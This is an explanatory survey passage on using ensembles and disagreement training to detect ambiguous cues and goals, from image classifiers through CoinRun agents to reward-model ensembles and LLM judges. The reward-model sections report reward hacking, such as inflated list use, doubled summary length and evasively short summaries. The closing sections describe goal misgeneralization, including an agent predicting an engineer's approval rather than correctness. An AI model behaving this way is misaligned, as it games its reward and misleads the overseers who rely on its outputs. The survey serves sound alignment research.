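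In the same experiments, D-BAT and DivDis did worse than an ordinary ensemble. With five members, their averaged predictions were 37.8% and 36.3% accurate on ImageNet-A, compared with 39.9% for the ordinary ensemble. The D-BAT members rarely disagreed, giving an average of 1.11 different labels per ordinary ImageNet photograph. However, Rubinstein and colleagues trained all the D-BAT members at once, on top of a frozen network, whereas Pagliardini and colleagues recommend training separate networks in sequence.

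Stronger disagreement is useful only if the members still fit the data. With one setting of their method, Rubinstein and colleagues got five members to give five different labels to nearly every image, but the ensemble's accuracy on ordinary photographs was 1%.

### Disagreeing because an input looks unfamiliar

A second network can also fit the training data and disagree on every unlabelled input without learning the intended cue. Suppose all the unlabelled photographs come from a new camera that adds a slight blue tint. The second network could classify untinted photographs by background and give the opposite answer on tinted ones. It would then contradict the first network on every unlabelled photograph without using the animal.

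This network would correctly label a tinted photograph of a cow in a desert, but it would mistake a cow for a camel in a tinted photograph of a meadow. If the desert photograph had no tint, both networks would wrongly agree that the cow was a camel.

Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT does not lead to different cues when a network can distinguish the unlabelled data from the training data more easily than it can learn another cue. Larger networks find such shortcuts more easily, so they need a smaller α. The paper used values from 1 down to one millionth. A large α is also harmful when the unlabelled data resemble the training data, because training for disagreement may then make the second network wrong where the first is right.

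The right settings can be hard to find. On the original Waterbirds, Pagliardini and colleagues used labelled validation images to choose an α of 0.0001, and D-BAT did better than ordinary training. Daniels and colleagues chose their settings without labelled images of the new kind, and D-BAT averaged only 60.2% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. D-BAT's accuracy also varied widely between their runs.

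ACE can fail in the same way, since its heads may learn to disagree about features unrelated to the intended cue. Daniels and colleagues suggest penalising differences between the network's internal features on labelled and unlabelled inputs, which would make a tint harder to exploit. A designer who knows the cues can also check for this with tinted photographs of cows in meadows. An animal classifier agrees with the background classifier on these photographs, while a network that responds to the tint disagrees with the background classifier.

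### What disagreement training can establish

If members that fit the training data disagree on an input, that input is ambiguous, whichever cues the members use. Agreement is weaker evidence that an input is unambiguous, even after disagreement training, because training penalises agreement only on the unlabelled inputs it uses. If those inputs include cows in deserts but no photographs taken at night, the members may still agree on night photographs that other functions fitting the training data would label differently.

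Invariant learning, a related approach, has a similar limit even though it uses labels. It trains on data from several environments to find features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), the intended features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data if the spurious feature does not vary distinguishably between environments.

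*DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) searches for disagreement among variants of a single pretrained network. It adds layers that adjust the network's internal features, then uses an evolutionary search to find settings for these layers that keep the accuracy but change the predictions. This requires no retraining, but as with dropout, all the variants depend on what the original network encodes.

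Full retraining also reaches some functions more easily than others. Benoit and colleagues measured this with an agreement score. To score a function, they used it to label some data, trained two networks on those labels from different seeds, and measured how often the networks agreed on new inputs. A high score means networks of this kind tend to learn the function consistently.

A labelling's score measures how consistently networks learn it. On CIFAR-10 images divided into two groups of five classes, the correct labelling scored 0.83, and a labelling that was random outside the training set scored 0.63. D-BAT and DivDis found functions that scored 0.82 and 0.81, close to the correct labelling, but these functions were only 60.1% and 57.3% accurate, which is not much better than guessing.

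Disagreement training also relies on this bias towards easily learned functions to succeed, since Benoit and colleagues proved that a large set of very different functions need not contain a good one. Pretraining can make the bias more helpful. On Waterbirds, it raised the worst-group accuracy of the better DivDis head from 28.9% to 81.3%, while the agreement score stayed high. Without suitable pretraining, an ensemble can miss the intended function even when that function disagrees with every member on many unlabelled inputs.

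## Do ensembles of reward models and policies cover the alternative goals?

Training can leave an agent's goal ambiguous, just as it can a classifier's rule. In CoinRun, a simple video game for testing learning agents, the agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, the agent earns the same reward whether its goal is to get the coin or to reach the right-hand end. The two goals conflict only when the coin is somewhere else.

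Such a goal can be written as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. An ensemble may consist of learned reward functions or of policies. In CoinRun, it covers both goals if, for each goal, at least one member fits it.

### Finding both goals in CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels of the game *CoinRun* with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often on the way. The agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

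The researchers then used ACE, which Daniels and colleagues later tested on images and text. An agent explored 50 of the new levels without reward, and ACE compared the images from those levels with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose the coin reward function after seeing one high-scoring image for each candidate. After further training on that function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels. An agent trained on the average of the two candidates, which required no human choice, got it in 65.42%.

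ACE's two candidates therefore covered both planted goals, while the standard agent followed only one. But ACE had images from levels where the goals conflict, and it produced exactly as many candidates as planted goals, so the test does not show whether it would find a third goal. The 71.70% is also hard to interpret, because it depends on both the reward function and how well the agent learned to play, and the paper gives no score for an agent trained with coins in random places.

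Outsiders cannot easily check the result because the researchers call the ACE algorithm proprietary and do not explain how it forms its candidates. Two of them worked at Aligned AI, the company behind ACE. Daniels and colleagues later described a version of the algorithm for classifiers but did not test it on CoinRun.

A policy may score low on the intended goal because it plays badly, rather than because it follows another goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses this problem in a maze game where a mouse must find cheese that usually lies in one corner during training. The researchers also scored each policy on reaching the corner, a reward they never used in training. The results suggest that policies that missed the cheese could still reach the corner.

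### Reward models that score alike in testing

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a response. Reward hacking occurs when the language model learns to score higher by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of giving better responses.

Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. If A and B are responses to the same prompt, with rewards r(A) and r(B), the standard formula is

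probability that people prefer B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(A) − r(B)))

How well a reward function fits preference data depends only on the differences between the rewards it gives to responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every reward for a prompt leaves the fit unchanged. This means infinitely many reward functions fit any set of preferences equally well. Functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt rank all responses to that prompt in the same order, so the alternatives that matter are those that rank new responses differently.

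Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for such differences on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies, and writing summaries consistent with their source. They pretrained T5, a language model, from scratch with five seeds at each of three sizes. They fine-tuned each pretrained model on each task with five more seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of accuracy on held-out data across the 25.

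| Task | 220 million weights | 770 million weights | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 71.4% ± 0.8 |
| Helpful replies | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 69.2% ± 0.6 |
| Factual summaries | 86.7% ± 0.9 | 88.3% ± 1.2 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

The reward models disagreed much more when they chose among new responses. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. For Reddit summaries and helpful replies, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses from the same 16 more than half the time, at every size.

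When one reward model was used to select responses, other reward models with the same pretraining seed also tended to overrate them. Reward models with a different pretraining seed gave the same responses clearly lower scores, and this gap remained in the larger models. Varying only the fine-tuning seed therefore misses some of the reward functions that fit the preference data. The pretraining seed also determined which sample of text each model was trained on, so part of the extra variety may come from different data.

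Agreement between the reward models also fell as a language model was trained against one of them. It fell furthest when the penalty for departing from the original language model was weak. Agreement was also lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds than between those with the same seed.

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. For Reddit summaries, they measured how often a larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the original language model. The rate was 85.3% with a single 3-billion-weight reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed in fine-tuning seed, and 90% with one whose members differed in pretraining seed. The larger reward model was trained on the same preferences, so it may share some of the ensemble's errors. Evaluation with a separate language model that was not trained on these preferences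 revealed more reward hacking.

### Errors that all the reward models share

Even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds did not eliminate reward hacking. For helpful replies, training against the ensemble raised the share of responses written as lists to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the human preference data. Because lists were equally common in both groups, a reward function that ignored list formatting would probably fit the data about as well, but such a function had too little influence in the ensemble to stop the change. Training against individual members produced about 50% lists for three of the five, so the other two may have favoured lists less strongly.

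For Reddit summaries, training against the ensemble doubled the length of the output and the amount of text copied from the post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but even these were much shorter than the trained model's, so the data provide little evidence about whether a summary twice as long is better. A reward function that favours length only up to a point could also fit the data, so the members' shared preference for very long summaries is probably false agreement.

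For factual summarization, every ensemble member rewarded short summaries with few numbers, which have fewer chances to contradict their source. Varying the pretraining seed was little better than varying the fine-tuning seed on this task.

### Why optimisation finds false agreement

False agreement among reward models may be rare on ordinary responses and still dominate after training, because training favors the responses that score highest. Suppose three reward models score two bad responses, each with a true value of 0. They give the first response 6, 0 and 0, and the second 3, 3 and 3. The second has the higher average and the higher minimum, so a language model trained to maximize either would learn to produce it, even over a good response that all three reward models correctly score at 2.

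*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that using the lowest score prevents this only if at least one member does not overrate the response. The ensemble therefore needs such a member for every bad response the language model might find. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses an ensemble to search for bad responses with high scores, and also acknowledges that the search may miss a response that all the reward models overrate.

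Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this mathematically. In a simple case, each member's score is the true quality plus a shared error c and an individual error u. If these errors are independent and average zero, then for J members

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

As with classifiers, disagreement reflects only the individual errors. We cannot calculate the shared error from the scores alone, because every score stays the same if we raise the assumed true quality of a response and lower the assumed shared error by the same amount.

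Searching through more responses makes the shared error more harmful. If the errors follow a bell curve and v is the variance of the average score's error, the best of K responses is overrated on average by at most

√(2v ln K)

Suppose Var(c) and Var(u) are both 0.5. With 64 responses, the limit is about 2.9 for one reward model, 2.2 for five and 2.0 for infinitely many. With a million responses, it is 3.7 even for an infinite ensemble, because a longer search finds responses with larger errors that all members share.

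This is compatible with a theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) on why averaging reward models from different training runs reduces reward hacking. The two are compatible because averaging doesn't remove an error that appears in every run.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged another model's solutions to school mathematics problems, and their combined judgement served as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, much as happened with a single judge.

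### Larger models and different base models

Reward models built on larger language models can still differ when they share training data. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same preferences, all starting from one 2-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma. The models' scores for one answer about who created Superman varied widely. Some of that spread could come from an arbitrary constant in each model's scores for a prompt, which does not affect how the model ranks responses.

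*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) obtained clearly distinct reward models by changing the training objective. It fitted eight models, based on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, so that the share of models preferring a response matched the share of people who preferred it. When people were divided, the models had to disagree to fit the data. The ensemble therefore represents differences that people have already expressed, but the objective does not require the models to differ on a question where people all gave the same label.

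Reward models trained on identical preference data can still differ if their base models differ. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models based on Llama or Gemma, with up to 27 billion weights. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". A Llama-based model, trained by the same developer on the same preferences, favoured "Freedom". More generally, the Llama models ranked words about achievement higher than the Gemma models did, and words about relationships lower.

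Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma versions with 2 to 3 billion weights. When they used about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even then a gap remained between these models and ones based on Qwen. An ensemble built on one base model could therefore miss values that another base model would favour, however many fine-tuning seeds it included. They did not test ensembles or vary the pretraining seed within one model family.

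Reward models built on the same base model can also share an error that training is likely to exploit. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model. If all members of an ensemble have the same base, they may all overrate the same style of response.

Mixing model families does not guarantee independent errors, however. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to choose the better of two responses and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. These judges worked from written instructions and were not trained reward models. From the average correlation ρ, the researchers calculated an effective number of independent judges:

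n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The table shows results on 400 pairs of responses. The three frontier judges were GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and the group of six also includes three Gemini models.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 3 frontier models | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
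| 6 frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| 6 frontier and 5 small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The frontier models came from different companies but often made the same mistakes. Adding small models doubled the effective number of judges, partly because the small models made many mistakes that the frontier models didn't. Disagreement with a less accurate judge does not necessarily reveal another goal that fits the data equally well. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that a panel of nine language models provided only about as much information as two independent votes, and that adding judges beyond five made little difference.

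Judges can also share an error because they share instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a language model on scores based on a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. Even strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. If a rubric leaves out an important quality, adding more judges that follow it will not cover a goal that includes that quality.

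### Policies that behave identically in training

A Rashomon set usually includes every model with nearly the lowest loss. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) uses a stricter definition for policies. The policies must learn from the same data and behave identically on the training task, visiting the same states with the same probabilities, but they must differ internally, for example in which inputs most influence their choices. Two equally successful policies that take different routes therefore do not belong to the same Rashomon set.

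It is hard to confirm from a few runs that policies behave identically, because the environment can be random. Gross and colleagues therefore used a program that computes every state a policy can reach and the probability of each transition. They trained 100 policies from different seeds to imitate an optimal taxi driver in a small simulated city, where the taxi had to complete five passenger trips without running out of fuel. Of these policies, 82 behaved identically and always completed the task.

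The researchers took five of these policies that differed internally and required more trips. The table shows the probability of completing them all.

| Policy | 5 trips | 6 trips | 7 trips | 8 trips | 9 or 10 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
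| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best choice among the members' actions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is a best case, in which a program that knows the whole environment chooses which member's action to take at each step. It shows that the ensemble contained the actions needed for ten trips, even though no member could complete nine. The majority vote did not select those actions, and at eight trips it did worse than the second policy alone.

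These results show that policies that behave identically in training can behave differently later, but not that they have different goals. All five learned to imitate the same driver, and the longer task measured only whether they succeeded. A policy that failed might have been following another goal or might have made mistakes in unfamiliar states. Two networks can also weigh their inputs differently and still choose the same action in every possible state, so internal differences are not evidence of different goals either.

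### When training allows either goal

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result about ambiguous goals. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every training condition. The goals diverge substantially if, under some new condition, every policy optimal for the second goal does very badly on the first.

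Suppose developers intend the first goal, and their training procedure could return any agent that performs optimally in training. An agent that always pursues the first goal and an agent that always pursues the second both meet that standard, so the procedure could return either. Under the new condition, the agent pursuing the second goal would do very badly on the intended one.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the agent could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These goals differ only on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice.

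The result assumes that training could produce any capable agent, and it gives no probability for either goal. Real training can strongly favour one goal, just as simplicity bias favours some cues over others. Every member of an ensemble of CoinRun agents could therefore head for the right-hand end of the level, even though an agent that goes for the coin would fit the training levels equally well.
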